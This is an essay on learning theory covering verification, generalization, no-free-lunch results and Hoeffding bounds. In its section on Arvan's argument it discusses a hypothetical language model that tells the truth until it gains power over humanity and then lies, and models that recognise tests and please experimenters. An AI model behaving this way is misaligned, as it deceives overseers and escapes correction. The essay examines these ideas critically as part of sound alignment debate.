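# Target functions, hypotheses and objective functions in machine learning: what can and cannot be verified on future data

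## The parts of a learning problem

Machine learning means constructing rules from data. In supervised learning, its most studied form, a program receives example inputs paired with the right outputs and returns a rule for producing outputs from new inputs. Spam filters and medical image classifiers use such rules. Programmers do not write these rules by hand, usually because nobody can state them.

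That also makes the rule hard to check. The examples give the right output only for inputs already labelled, and people want to use the rule on other inputs. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied for decades how far anyone can establish in advance that a learned rule will be good enough on those inputs, and their vocabulary is fairly settled.

### A mango buyer's problem

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the vocabulary with the example of a shopper at the Groningen market who wants to tell from colour and softness whether a mango is good. The example is based on one about papayas in *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook.

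Each mango is an *input*: a pair of numbers, with colour running from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown) and softness from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Every possible mango is therefore a point in a square. The *output*, or label, is 1 for good and 0 for not good. The *target function* is the unknown rule that assigns the right label to each point. An *example* is a point together with its label, and the shopper collects examples by buying mangoes and eating them. Suppose she has eaten 300 and sets the records of 100 aside. (These figures, and all later ones about mangoes, are invented.)

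The *learner* is the algorithm that takes the other 200 examples and returns a *hypothesis*, which is a function from the square to the two labels. A trained model is a hypothesis. The learner chooses from a set of functions called the *hypothesis class*. One simple class is the linear separators, which divide the square with a straight line and label everything on one side good. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use rectangles to classify papayas, counting a fruit as tasty if its colour and softness each fall between two limits. A neural network's class contains every function that some setting of its connection weights can express. A line takes about three numbers to write down and the 200 examples take 600, so a hypothesis can also serve as a compressed form of the data.

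A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong one output is. For mangoes, it can be 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. For numerical outputs, such as a baby's birth weight predicted from ultrasound measurements, a common choice is the squared difference between prediction and truth. The *empirical risk* of a hypothesis is its average loss on the examples at hand. If the shopper's line mislabels 22 of the 200 mangoes, its empirical risk is 0.11. The *true risk* is the expected loss on a new example from the distribution of interest, which here is the probability that the line mislabels the next mango. The shopper can compute the empirical risk but not the true risk, because the true risk depends on mangoes that nobody has tasted. The difference between the two is the *generalization gap*.

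The *i.i.d. assumption* (for "independent and identically distributed") connects the two risks. Under this assumption, all examples, past and future, come independently from one fixed distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. A new supplier or a wet summer could break it by causing a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the mangoes on sale.

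An obvious strategy for the learner is *empirical risk minimization*, which means choosing the hypothesis in the class with the lowest empirical risk. This can fail badly when the class is too rich. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David imagine papayas spread evenly over a square of area 2, tasty exactly when they fall inside an inner square of area 1. A hypothesis that gives every fruit in the sample its recorded label and calls every other fruit not tasty has an empirical risk of 0 but a true risk of 1/2, the same as random guessing. This is *overfitting*, and their textbook's remedy is to fix a restricted hypothesis class before seeing the data. The restriction is one kind of *inductive bias*, which is anything that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the data equally well.

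The 100 mangoes set aside form a *held-out test set*. The learner had no access to them, so memorization cannot lower the risk on them, and that risk is an unbiased estimate of the true risk. If the line mislabels 17 of the 100, the estimate is 0.17, higher than the 0.11 on the training examples.

Last comes the *objective function*, the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. It need not be the empirical risk. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write its general form as

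objective = experience term + λ × regularization term

The experience term measures performance on the training data, usually as the average loss in supervised learning. The regularization term penalizes some hypotheses, such as those with large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimizing the number of errors is computationally hard even for linear separators, so practitioners often substitute a smoother loss that is easier to minimize. The whole objective is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of what the shopper cares about, presumably a pleasant mango at a fair price.

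### Whether there is a target function to find

The definitions so far assume that each point in the square has one right label. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David start with this assumption but later drop it, because two papayas of the same colour and softness may well taste different, and no function of those two features could then label both correctly. They replace the labelling function with a probability distribution, and the target function becomes the true probability of each output given the input.

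Suppose that 80% of mangoes with colour 0.6 and softness 0.5 are good. The best prediction at that point is "good", and it is wrong one time in five. The *Bayes optimal predictor* makes the more probable guess at every point. Its true risk, the *Bayes risk*, is the lowest that any hypothesis using only these two features can have. The target function and the Bayes risk depend in part on what the shopper measures, so both might change if she also recorded smell.

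Learning theory needs a fixed target because, as Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, no learner could predict the next label if a fresh toss of a fair coin labelled each example. This explains why theorists assume a fixed target, but it is not evidence that one exists for mangoes or borrowers. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives time series as a case where it would be false to assume a fixed distribution. *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the main approaches to training and evaluation generally presuppose a true target that exists in the world, and raises the sceptical possibility that there may be none.

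Höltgen and Williamson (2024) develop that scepticism furthest in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*. They argue that in predictions about people there is no true distribution from which the data come. If it is defined as the actual frequencies in a whole population, such as everybody in the United States over ten or twenty years, then the "true" probability for people with a given set of attributes depends on the period chosen, especially when few people have those attributes. They imagine a very favourable credit profile that fits three people among millions, two of whom happened to default. Few lenders would accept that the true probability of default for that profile is 2/3.

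Höltgen and Williamson also ran a test on US census data, predicting income in 2018 with models trained either on 2017 alone or on 2014 to 2017. In the four largest states, the two versions were about equally accurate, but for about 10% of people the predictions from the two versions of the tuned models differed by at least 10%. A defender of true distributions can reply that the distribution shifted between years. Höltgen and Williamson answer that such a shift can be almost arbitrary when each probability rests on two or three people. This seems right for individuals described in fine detail and less of a concern for coarse groups. They accept the idealization of a true distribution for stable devices such as roulette wheels.

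Little of the mathematics depends on the outcome. Höltgen and Williamson restate a classical theorem for a finite population. In their version, only a small proportion of the training sets that could be drawn from the population give a large difference between the error on the drawn cases and the error on the rest. The shopper could therefore talk about the mangoes on sale this season without mentioning a distribution. But to conclude that her own draw is probably not one with a large difference, she has to assume that every draw was equally likely, which Höltgen and Williamson acknowledge is a further assumption.

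### Where the error comes from

When a trained model has a higher true risk than the Bayes optimal predictor, the difference is its *excess error*. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split it into three parts. Write R for true risk, and let

- b be the Bayes optimal predictor,
- c be the hypothesis in the class with the lowest true risk,
- e be the hypothesis in the class with the lowest empirical risk,
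- t be the hypothesis that training returned.

Then

R(t) − R(b) = [R(c) − R(b)] + [R(e) − R(c)] + [R(t) − R(e)]

The brackets are, in order, the *approximation error*, the *estimation error* and the *optimization error*. (Bottou and Bousquet average each over the random choice of training set; the identity also holds for a single one.) For the shopper, who uses linear separators, the numbers might look like this:

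| Hypothesis | True risk | Error added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| b, Bayes optimal predictor | 0.08 | |
| c, best possible line | 0.12 | 0.04 approximation |
| e, line with the fewest errors on the 200 mangoes | 0.15 | 0.03 estimation |
| t, line that training returned | 0.16 | 0.01 optimization |

Half of the excess error of 0.08 is approximation error, which arises because good mangoes are in the middle of the square, neither hard nor mushy, and a straight line cannot enclose them. Rectangles might reduce this part. In general, a larger class lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, because more hypotheses can fit the sample by chance. More mangoes lower the estimation error, and more computation lowers the optimization error.

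These remedies compete for resources. Bottou and Bousquet show that when data are plentiful but computing time is limited, a learner can do better by optimizing less precisely and processing more examples. In their analysis of linear models, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each randomly chosen example, was among the best methods for reaching low true risk, although it was among the worst for minimizing empirical risk.

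The decomposition is a way of accounting for error, but nobody can fill in the table except in invented cases. The shopper observes that t makes 22 errors on the training mangoes and 17 on the test mangoes, but not the values 0.08, 0.12 and 0.15. She therefore cannot tell from a disappointing test result alone whether to change the class, buy more fruit or train for longer.

Two details trip up readers who compare sources. Maier and colleagues describe all three terms as non-negative, but the optimization error can fall below zero. The line e has the fewest errors on the sample, which does not give it the lowest true risk, and training that stops early might return a line with a true risk of 0.14. The term would then be −0.01. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, avoid this by measuring optimization error on the empirical risk. If e makes 20 errors on the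 200 mangoes and t makes 22, the optimization error is 0.01 and cannot be negative. The equation then becomes an upper bound:

excess error ≤ approximation error + optimization error + 2 × (largest gap between true and empirical risk in the class)

If the largest gap is 0.05, the bound is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.15, nearly twice the actual 0.08. Sterkenburg and colleagues define "approximation error" differently, as the true risk of the best hypothesis in the class, without subtracting the Bayes risk. Their figure for the shopper would be 0.12, compared with 0.04 under Bottou and Bousquet's definition.

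Maier and colleagues conclude from the decomposition that a trained model almost surely fails to optimize its own objective on the population it will be used on, since in practice no term is exactly zero. That is hard to dispute, but it leaves the size of the failure open, since it would hold for an excess error of one in a million as well as one in twelve.

### What universal approximation theorems establish

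Neural networks can make the approximation error very small, at least in principle. George Cybenko proved an early result of this kind in 1989. As *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) sets it out, a network with one hidden layer can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, given enough units in that layer. The network has the form

φ(x) = Σ wᵢ σ(vᵢ · x + aᵢ) + a

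where each unit i takes a weighted sum of the inputs, shifts it by aᵢ and passes it through an S-shaped curve σ, and the network adds up the results with weights wᵢ. Later proofs cover every continuous σ that is not a polynomial. The shopper's square is a closed and bounded region, and the probability that a mango is good plausibly varies continuously with colour and softness. So some network gives that probability to within 0.01 at every point of the square.

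This is a claim about what the class contains. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, places such theorems at a stage before training. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about gradient descent, which may never reach an excellent setting of the weights even if one exists. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) adds that the theorems guarantee nothing about performance on new data. A class rich enough to make the approximation error small also contains bad hypotheses. If no two tasted mangoes at the same point have different labels, Cybenko's theorem guarantees that the class also contains networks that label all 200 correctly and are wrong almost everywhere else.

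The basic theorem also doesn't give the size of network needed, but Jiao and colleagues review results that do. For one family of deep networks, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−s/d), where n is the number of parameters, d is the number of input features and s measures how smooth the target function is. With s = 1, halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many parameters for two features and about a million times as many for twenty. Andrew Barron found a much better rate for functions that meet a condition on their Fourier transform. Their error shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is now the number of units, regardless of the number of features. Which rate applies depends on the target function, which is unknown.

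Mathematicians have proved that, for some networks, training finds a good hypothesis. Jiao and colleagues present guarantees that cover approximation, estimation and optimization together, for networks built from many small subnetworks in parallel and trained with a version of gradient descent that keeps the weights inside a fixed region. The guarantees require a sufficiently smooth target and i.i.d. examples. Jiao and colleagues list extending such results beyond particular architectures and training constraints as one of the open problems.

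### Three meanings of "verify"

Verifying a model means establishing, before anyone knows the outcomes, that it is good enough on future inputs. People use "verify" to mean at least three different things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The strictest form of verification is a proof that the hypothesis is right on every input. For the mango line, this means proving that it agrees with the target function at every point of the square. Servedio observes that a learner may need to see every possible input before it can rule out errors in rare corner cases. If the labels are noisy, the claim has to be stated differently, since a point may have no single right label. Proof is more feasible when somebody has written down what the output must be. For example, a little algebra settles whether a given line ever classifies a mango with softness above 0.95 as good, without any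 tasting. But this shows only that the line meets the written condition. Whether all such mangoes are bad depends on the target function. Proving the hypothesis right on every input therefore requires a correct and explicit statement of the required output for each one, and a proof that the hypothesis meets it.

A weaker result is a bound on average error that holds with high probability. Leslie Valiant gave this kind of result a standard form in 1984, called "probably approximately correct" learning. A learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a hypothesis with a true risk of at most ε. The allowance ε covers inputs too rare to have appeared in the sample, and δ covers the chance that the sample was unrepresentative. Valiant's setting assumes that the target function belongs to a known class. Without that assumption, the usual guarantee is that the hypothesis's true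 risk is probably within ε of that of the best hypothesis in the class. For the shopper, that means a true risk close to 0.12, but she can't learn that number from the guarantee.

In *Machine Learning Foundations*, Lin uses "verification" for the simplest case, checking one hypothesis, chosen beforehand, against a sample. In Lin's example, a friend claims that a certain stock rises in the afternoon whenever it fell in the morning, and falls in the afternoon whenever it rose in the morning. The rule held on 80 of 100 days picked at random from the past ten years. On Lin's account, one can conclude at most that the rule will likely make money over the next 100 days if the market behaves as it did in those ten years. A bound of this kind requires evidence that there were enough examples and that they were drawn independently from the distribution in which people will use the hypothesis. It also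 requires evidence that the hypothesis was fixed before anyone looked at the examples or, failing that, that the bound covers every hypothesis the learner could have chosen.

People may also mean that a model is adequate for a purpose. Suppose two lines each have a true risk of 0.16, but one errs by rejecting good mangoes and the other by accepting bad ones. The 0–1 loss gives both the same score. A shopper might not care which she uses, but an exporter who ships whatever the line accepts would care a great deal. Maier and colleagues trace the general problem to the difficulty of expressing human goals in a formal objective. More labelled mangoes cannot settle whether a line is adequate, because the choice of labels and loss is part of what is in doubt. The evidence has to show that the measured risk reflects what users need, on the inputs they will meet, and that it is low enough given the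 harm each kind of error does them. A line that is wrong about one mango in six may be adequate for a shopper whose own guesses are wrong about one in three.

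## Logic: why past examples do not fix future answers

Examples alone can prove a hypothesis right on every input only when they cover every input, and a short counting argument shows why.

### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose that a target function assigns one of k outputs to each of n inputs, and that somebody has observed the right output for m of them. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, count the functions that could still be the target. The count takes three steps:

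1. At the m observed inputs, a function that fits has no freedom, because its outputs must match the observations.
2. At each of the other n − m inputs it can give any of the k outputs, whatever it gives elsewhere. Multiplying these choices together gives k^(n−m) functions that fit.
3. Now choose one unobserved input and one output for it. The remaining n − m − 1 inputs are still free, so k^(n−m−1) of the fitting functions give the chosen output there. This number is the same for all k outputs.

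The functions that fit the observations therefore split evenly among the k possible answers at any unobserved input, with 1/k of them giving each answer. More observations reduce the number of fitting functions but don't change these fractions at inputs that remain unobserved.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. After someone has tasted six kinds, 2² = 4 functions from kind to tastiness fit the results. Whatever a learner predicts for the last two kinds, it is right about both under one of these functions, about one under two of them, and about neither under the fourth. Even if none of the six kinds was tasty, a learner that predicts the last two won't be tasty is right as often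 across the four functions as a learner that predicts they will be.

A count is not a probability, though. Nothing in the three steps makes the fitting functions equally likely to be the target.

### Two rules for arithmetic modulo 19

Ebtekar and colleagues work through an example in which the inputs and outputs are numbers modulo 19, which run from 0 to 18 and then wrap around, so that 18 + 1 = 0. Given that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, the problem is to predict where 0 goes. Sixteen inputs are unobserved, so 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, fit the observations. For each of the 19 possible answers at 0, about 15 quintillion of these functions give that answer.

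Two of the functions that fit are

f₁(x) = x

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The product in f₂ is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ agrees with f₁ at all three observed inputs. At 0 the product is (−4)(−8)(−11) = −352, and adding 361 (19 × 19) gives 9, so f₁ predicts 0 and f₂ predicts 9. Because 19 is prime, the product is zero nowhere else, and the two rules give different predictions for all 16 unobserved inputs. One more observation would eliminate at least one of the two rules, but 15 quintillion other functions would still fit the data.

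Almost everybody prefers f₁ to f₂, but the size of the hypothesis class does not justify this preference, because each function belongs to a class of 361. f₁ is one of the 19² = 361 straight lines a₁x + a₀. A student of learning theory might compare these with the 19⁴ = 130,321 cubics, which include f₂, and argue that a good fit by a cubic is unremarkable because some cubic fits any four observations. But f₂ also belongs to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which has 361 members too. In each small class, the first two observations determine one function, f₁ or f₂, and that function also fits the third observation.

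Ebtekar and colleagues admit that their second class looks like cheating, since they built it from f₂ after seeing the data. Fixing the class in advance would prevent this, but it would not show that the class contains anything close to the target. The two classes are symmetrical in that respect, since the cubic class does well and the straight lines do badly if f₂ is the target. A learner also cannot rely on low polynomial degree in general. Low-degree polynomials would do very badly if the target sent every input below 10 to 0 and every other input to 10, a rule most people would also call simple.

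### Held-out tests and earlier problems

Practitioners usually test a hypothesis on held-out examples before trusting it. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a statistician with no preferences among functions who does the same. She draws a hypothesis at random from those that fit the training data, tests it on held-out inputs, and discards it if it fails. In the modulo-19 problem with two held-out inputs, about one draw in 361 passes. The hypothesis that eventually passes is a random choice among the functions that fit all five observations, and its answer at 0 is still right one time in 19. The test labels have become two more observations, so Step 3 applies with m = 5 instead of m = 3.

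The statistician would face the same problem if she had tested only one hypothesis instead of hundreds. Suppose she picks f₁ beforehand and it passes. This is more impressive, because a rule with no connection to the target would pass only one time in 361, but the count at 0 is still even. To become more confident about 0, she needs a reason to think that whatever made f₁ right on the test inputs also applies at 0. Under the i.i.d. assumption, random selection of the test inputs can provide a statistical reason, but the examples alone do not.

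Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting result also applies to *meta-learning*, or learning to learn, in which a learner gets its inductive bias from earlier problems. For example, if straight lines worked on those problems, the learner might favor them on the next. Suppose there are N problems in order, each with a function from n inputs to k outputs as its answer. There are kⁿ such functions, and each can be given a number. Predicting the answer to the next problem from the answers to earlier ones is then an ordinary learning problem, with N inputs (the problems) and kⁿ outputs (the numbered functions). By the original result, the possible continuations split evenly over all kⁿ functions. For modulo-19 problems, that is 19¹⁹ functions, or about 2 × 10²⁴. Even if the first thousand problems all had straight lines as their answers, each of these functions would still have an equal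 share of the continuations for problem 1,001.

Ebtekar and colleagues extend the argument to evolution with a toy model. In an infinite population, each creature is born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day brings one input, and a creature survives only if its function returns that input unchanged. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's function returns those three numbers unchanged. If all functions were equally common at the start, only one in 19 of these creatures survives a fourth day with a new input, so three days of selection have not improved the population's odds on new inputs. A population that started with more of the right functions would do better. They think real evolution started this way, because simple computing mechanisms arise more often than complicated ones, and they go on to defend a preference for short programs.

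### Hume and Goodman

The counting result is a finite version of a problem David Hume described in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that even after people have seen two things constantly go together, they have "no reason to draw any inference" about cases beyond their experience. A textbook section called *Limitations* quotes this passage before its account of machine learning without assumptions.

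Hume's argument, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconstruct it, starts from the premise that inferences from past to future assume that nature is uniform. Pure logic can't justify that assumption, because there is no contradiction in nature changing its course. The counting result makes this point concrete by listing the alternatives. Experience can't justify it either, because concluding that nature will stay uniform from the fact that it has been so far already assumes uniformity. The appeal to earlier learning problems is circular in the same way.

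Nelson Goodman added a further difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, in the 1950s. Given some future date, a thing is *grue* if somebody examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. The arguments "all emeralds so far have been green, so the next will be" and "all emeralds so far have been grue, so the next will be" have the same form and rest on the same evidence. But for an emerald first examined after the date, the first implies that it will be green and the second that it will be blue. So even somebody who accepts Hume's uniformity of nature does not yet know which regularity to extend to future cases.

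Goodman argued that whether a color word needs a date in its definition depends on the starting vocabulary, so the date in the definition of "grue" does not show that the word is artificial. Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before the date and otherwise green. A speaker who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen.

The same problem arises when computer scientists choose how to encode data. *Limitations* describes eight cases by three binary features x, y and z, and then by three others: a is 1 when an odd number of x, y and z are 1, b is 1 when x and y differ, and c is 1 when y and z differ. Both encodings identify every case. The rule "an odd number of x, y and z are 1" needs a large decision tree in the first encoding, and no linear separator can express it. In the second encoding, that rule is just a, while the feature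 y becomes "an odd number of a, b and c are 1". A learner that prefers simple hypotheses may therefore generalize differently from the same facts, depending on how they are encoded.

The textbook argues that this is less worrying than it looks because language has evolved to be useful and people often choose data formats that make learning work. This plausibly explains why simplicity has served well so far. But using it to justify simplicity on the next problem relies on past usefulness, so the meta-learning result applies here too.

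### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

In papers from 1992 onwards, David Wolpert turned this kind of reasoning into a claim about algorithms, which became known as the no-free-lunch theorem. He set it out at length in 1996. The theorem concerns a learning algorithm's error on inputs missing from the training set, averaged over all possible target functions with equal weight on each. With two labels and the 0–1 loss, this average is 1/2 for every algorithm and every training set that leaves some inputs out. If each input has one right label, the result follows from step 3 above. At each unseen input, half of the functions that fit the training data agree with the hypothesis, whatever it is. Wolpert's version also covers noisy labels, by averaging over the possible probabilities of each label. For other losses, the average is not necessarily the same for every algorithm.

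Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate this with someone guessing on three successive mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. An algorithm specifies a guess for each of the seven possible records of past mornings (one empty record at the start, two after one morning and four after two), so there are 2⁷ = 128 algorithms. Each of them, including the one that always expects the opposite of what happened before, makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one.

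In his later paper *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that the training inputs are left out so that the error measure does not include the ability to reproduce a training set, which is usually not of interest and can mislead. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this measure is clearly better than true risk when labels are noisy, because there is then still something to estimate even for inputs already seen.

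Wolpert concluded that cross-validation, which chooses the method that performs best on data held back from training, has no more formal justification than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the worst performer. This conclusion concerns what anyone can formally verify about algorithms without assumptions about the target. He expressly did not claim that algorithms are equivalent in practice.

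Critics objected to the equal weights. Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that weighting all targets equally describes a universe in which the label of every unseen case is a fair coin toss. After a million green emeralds, the next would be as likely to be blue as green, so learning fails in such a universe by stipulation. Gerhard Schurz made a related point about infinite sequences of two outcomes, where equal weighting gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no computer program could generate. Somebody who adopts these weights is therefore certain that the world is disorderly, rather than suspending judgment about it.

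Wolpert had anticipated this, and had described such a universe in 1992. In the 1996 paper he accepted that other weights would favour some algorithms, but replied that as many choices of weights favour algorithm A over B as the reverse, so whoever uses A has to show that the true weights favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this argument just applies equal weighting to the choices of weights, where it is no better supported. They also doubt that an objective probability distribution over possible worlds is meaningful, and hold that the burden of proof is on Wolpert. They seem clearly right about the equal weights, but this does not show that any particular algorithm is good, and part of the theorem holds without averaging.

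Every algorithm whose only input is data still has some target on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In the version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, the sample contains at most half of the possible inputs, and some target gives the algorithm an expected true risk of at least 1/4 while another algorithm has a risk of zero. If all inputs are equally likely, at least half of the probability lies on unseen inputs. By the counting result, the algorithm is wrong on half of those when averaged over all targets. Its average risk is therefore at least 1/4, so at least one target must give it a risk that high.

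### Guarantees relative to a hypothesis class

Learning theorists can prove some algorithms better than others, even though every algorithm fails somewhere. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain this by separating two kinds of algorithm. The no-free-lunch theorem is about algorithms that take only data and return a hypothesis. Empirical risk minimization, as textbooks define it, also takes a hypothesis class, so it can be judged by whether it does about as well as the best hypothesis in that class. For suitable classes and i.i.d. examples, theorists can prove that it probably does. They cannot prove this of the opposite method, which picks the hypothesis with the most errors on the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald use a similar argument to defend cross-validation against its reverse.

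In the modulo-19 problem, empirical risk minimization returns f₁ when given the straight lines and f₂ when given the class built from f₂. "Empirical risk minimization with straight lines" is a data-only algorithm, and it fails on some targets. The general method does not fix a class. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that the method is justified relative to the class it is given, but that no class is justified absolutely.

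Bayesian learning has the same structure, with a prior probability distribution as the second input. If the prior expresses someone's beliefs, then no other algorithm has a lower expected risk according to those beliefs. This result gives someone with different beliefs no reason to prefer the algorithm.

The reply shifts the question to where the class comes from. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who accused Hume of a logical slip. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one. A mango shopper needs only a narrower assumption than the uniformity of nature, such as that ripeness changes gradually with colour in the varieties on sale, and she can ask a grower about that. The grower's answer rests on further assumptions, which rest on others, without end. Samir Okasha, another philosopher, finds this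 regress less troubling than Hume's circle. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think that settles the matter, but they consider the picture much closer to how real inquiries go.

The guarantee in this reply is true, but its value depends on the class, because a hypothesis "nearly as good as the best hypothesis in the class" is of little use if the best is bad. As Ebtekar and colleagues note, small classes protect against overfitting but not against *underfitting*, where nothing in the class is close to the target. The learner can usually detect underfitting. For example, if f₁ is the target, the learner can see that the class built from f₂ fits most random samples of three or more points poorly. But the learner can't tell when a class that fits the inputs sampled so far will go wrong on kinds of input not yet sampled.

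### Arvan's argument about language models

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) applies this reasoning to the goals of large language models. Here the unknown function is the trained model's behaviour, and the learners are the researchers who observe it. Arvan compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and to lie after that. Both fit all the evidence up to that moment, so he concludes that no research can establish whether a model will misbehave until it is too late. That date has since passed, which rules out the second function but not similar functions with later dates.

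The second function is built like "grue". Arvan's claim has two parts that need separate treatment. The article's central claim is that researchers can never reliably tell from finite evidence whether a model is aligned, meaning that its behaviour accords with human values. In the paper behind it, published in *AI & Society*, Arvan calls interpretability and alignment "fool's errands" and adds that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect.

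The claim about probability does not follow from the existence of infinitely many misaligned alternatives, because probabilities depend on how the functions are weighted. Nearly all functions that fit a model's past outputs continue with random characters, and only a tiny minority continue with coherent lies or coherent truths. If all these functions were equally probable, we should expect any chatbot's next answer to be gibberish. Arvan presumably would not accept that conclusion, and users have received a great many coherent answers.

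The claim about evidence is stronger. The counting result proves it if "reliably" means with logical certainty and the evidence is a finite record of behaviour. But researchers also have the model's weights, which specify its function completely, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can work out the output probabilities for any prompt. Nobody has an equivalent specification for emeralds. The difficulty is to derive a general statement about all prompts without running them one at a time.

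A device can be verified even when it has too many possible inputs to test them all. A commenter on a forum post, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, gives the example of the circuits that divide numbers in a microprocessor. Nobody could test every pair of numbers in a lifetime, and in 1994 a division bug led to a recall that cost Intel 475 million dollars. Intel then turned to formal verification, which means proving from the design that a circuit meets its specification. The example has limited use for AI alignment, because "human values" lacks the exact definition that division has. The commenter also calls a method that would keep a superhuman AI aligned "a much taller order".

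### Bridges, medicines and people

A common objection to arguments like Arvan's is that they would also rule out trust that is reasonable. For example, the hypothesis "this bridge will carry traffic until January 1, 2030, and then collapse" fits every inspection to date. If the existence of such alternatives were enough to make trust unreasonable, it would be unreasonable to trust any bridge.

The forum post raises the same difficulty about gravity. It suggests in reply that assuming the simplest explanation may be safe for nature but not for language models, because learning algorithms can have complex unintended consequences. This may be right, but it gives up the purely logical argument. If unlimited alternatives do not undermine trust in gravity, the case against trusting a language model has to rest on something particular to language models.

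Engineers have particular reasons to ignore the 2030 rule. The strength of steel depends on load, corrosion and temperature, and they know of nothing that connects it to the calendar. These reasons are themselves inductive and have gaps. In *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (a review whose prose, Fauriat discloses, was written by a language model), Fauriat (2026) observes that a safety factor of 1.5 covers only the kinds of failure that engineers thought to list. The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost because the analysis gave too little weight to how its rubber seals would behave at temperatures below those in the data. Such a failure gives engineers a reason to worry about untested temperatures, but not about arbitrary dates.

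Similarly, no trial can rule out that a drug which worked for all its patients will poison the next person treated. Doctors disregard this possibility because no known mechanism would produce it. They worry instead about patients unlike those in the trial and about harms that take longer to appear than the trial lasted, which is why regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval.

People are the hardest case for Arvan because they are his model of what can work. He holds that adequate alignment is achievable only as it is with human beings, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But the evidence that deterrence works is also finite. The record of everyone who has obeyed the law so far is consistent with their obeying it only until they are strong enough to ignore it. If finite evidence cannot support trust in a safety test, it cannot support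 trust in policing either. Arvan could reply that policing does not depend on prediction because it corrects misbehaviour after the fact. That would not help with the case that worries him most, where misbehaviour comes when correction is no longer possible.

The objection therefore succeeds against the argument as a general proof, but Arvan also makes the more specific claim that language models can recognize when researchers are testing them and give the answers likely to satisfy the experimenters. People often behave differently when they are inspected. If language models do too, researchers have a reason to take "behaves well until it matters" seriously that they do not have for a steel bridge, which behaves the same whether or not anyone inspects it. The strength of that reason depends on how often and under what conditions models behave this way, which researchers can find out only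 by experiment.

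## Statistical theory: what a test sample can guarantee

Although past examples do not determine the correct answer for any untested input, a random sample can be used to estimate how often a hypothesis errs across a whole population. Lin compares the problem to a bin of orange and green marbles. A random handful does not reveal the colour of any marble still in the bin, but if the handful is large, its share of orange marbles is probably close to the share in the bin.

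### One hypothesis and a fresh sample

To apply this to learning, let each marble be a possible input, and colour it orange if the hypothesis gets it wrong. With the 0–1 loss, the share of orange in the bin is the true risk and the share in the sample is the empirical risk. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be. For N independent draws and any margin ε,

P(|empirical risk − true risk| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²N)

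The right-hand side contains neither the true risk nor the distribution of inputs, so people can use the inequality without knowing either. To find the sample size for a given margin, set the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable chance of a misleading sample, and solve for N:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of one percentage point (ε = 0.01) at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this gives 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 examples. Halving the margin requires four times as many examples. With 100 test mangoes, the mango shopper gets a margin of 0.136. The shopper's line mislabelled 17 of them, so at 95% confidence its true risk is between about 0.03 and 0.31.

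The 95% describes the procedure, which would give a range that misses the true risk for at most 5% of the samples she could have drawn. The range is wider than it has to be because Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible true risk. In one of Lin's exercises, 40% of the marbles are orange, and the probability that a sample of ten contains at most one orange marble is about 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality only shows that this probability is at most 0.33. An exact calculation for the shopper would give a range of about 0.10 to 0.26.

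### Choosing among many hypotheses

The calculation assumes that the developer fixed the hypothesis before drawing the sample. Lin shows why this matters with the example of 150 students who each toss a fair coin five times. The probability that at least one of them gets five heads is over 99%, so five heads is no evidence that the student's coin is biased. Similarly, if a developer tests many hypotheses and reports only the best score, luck may account for much of that score.

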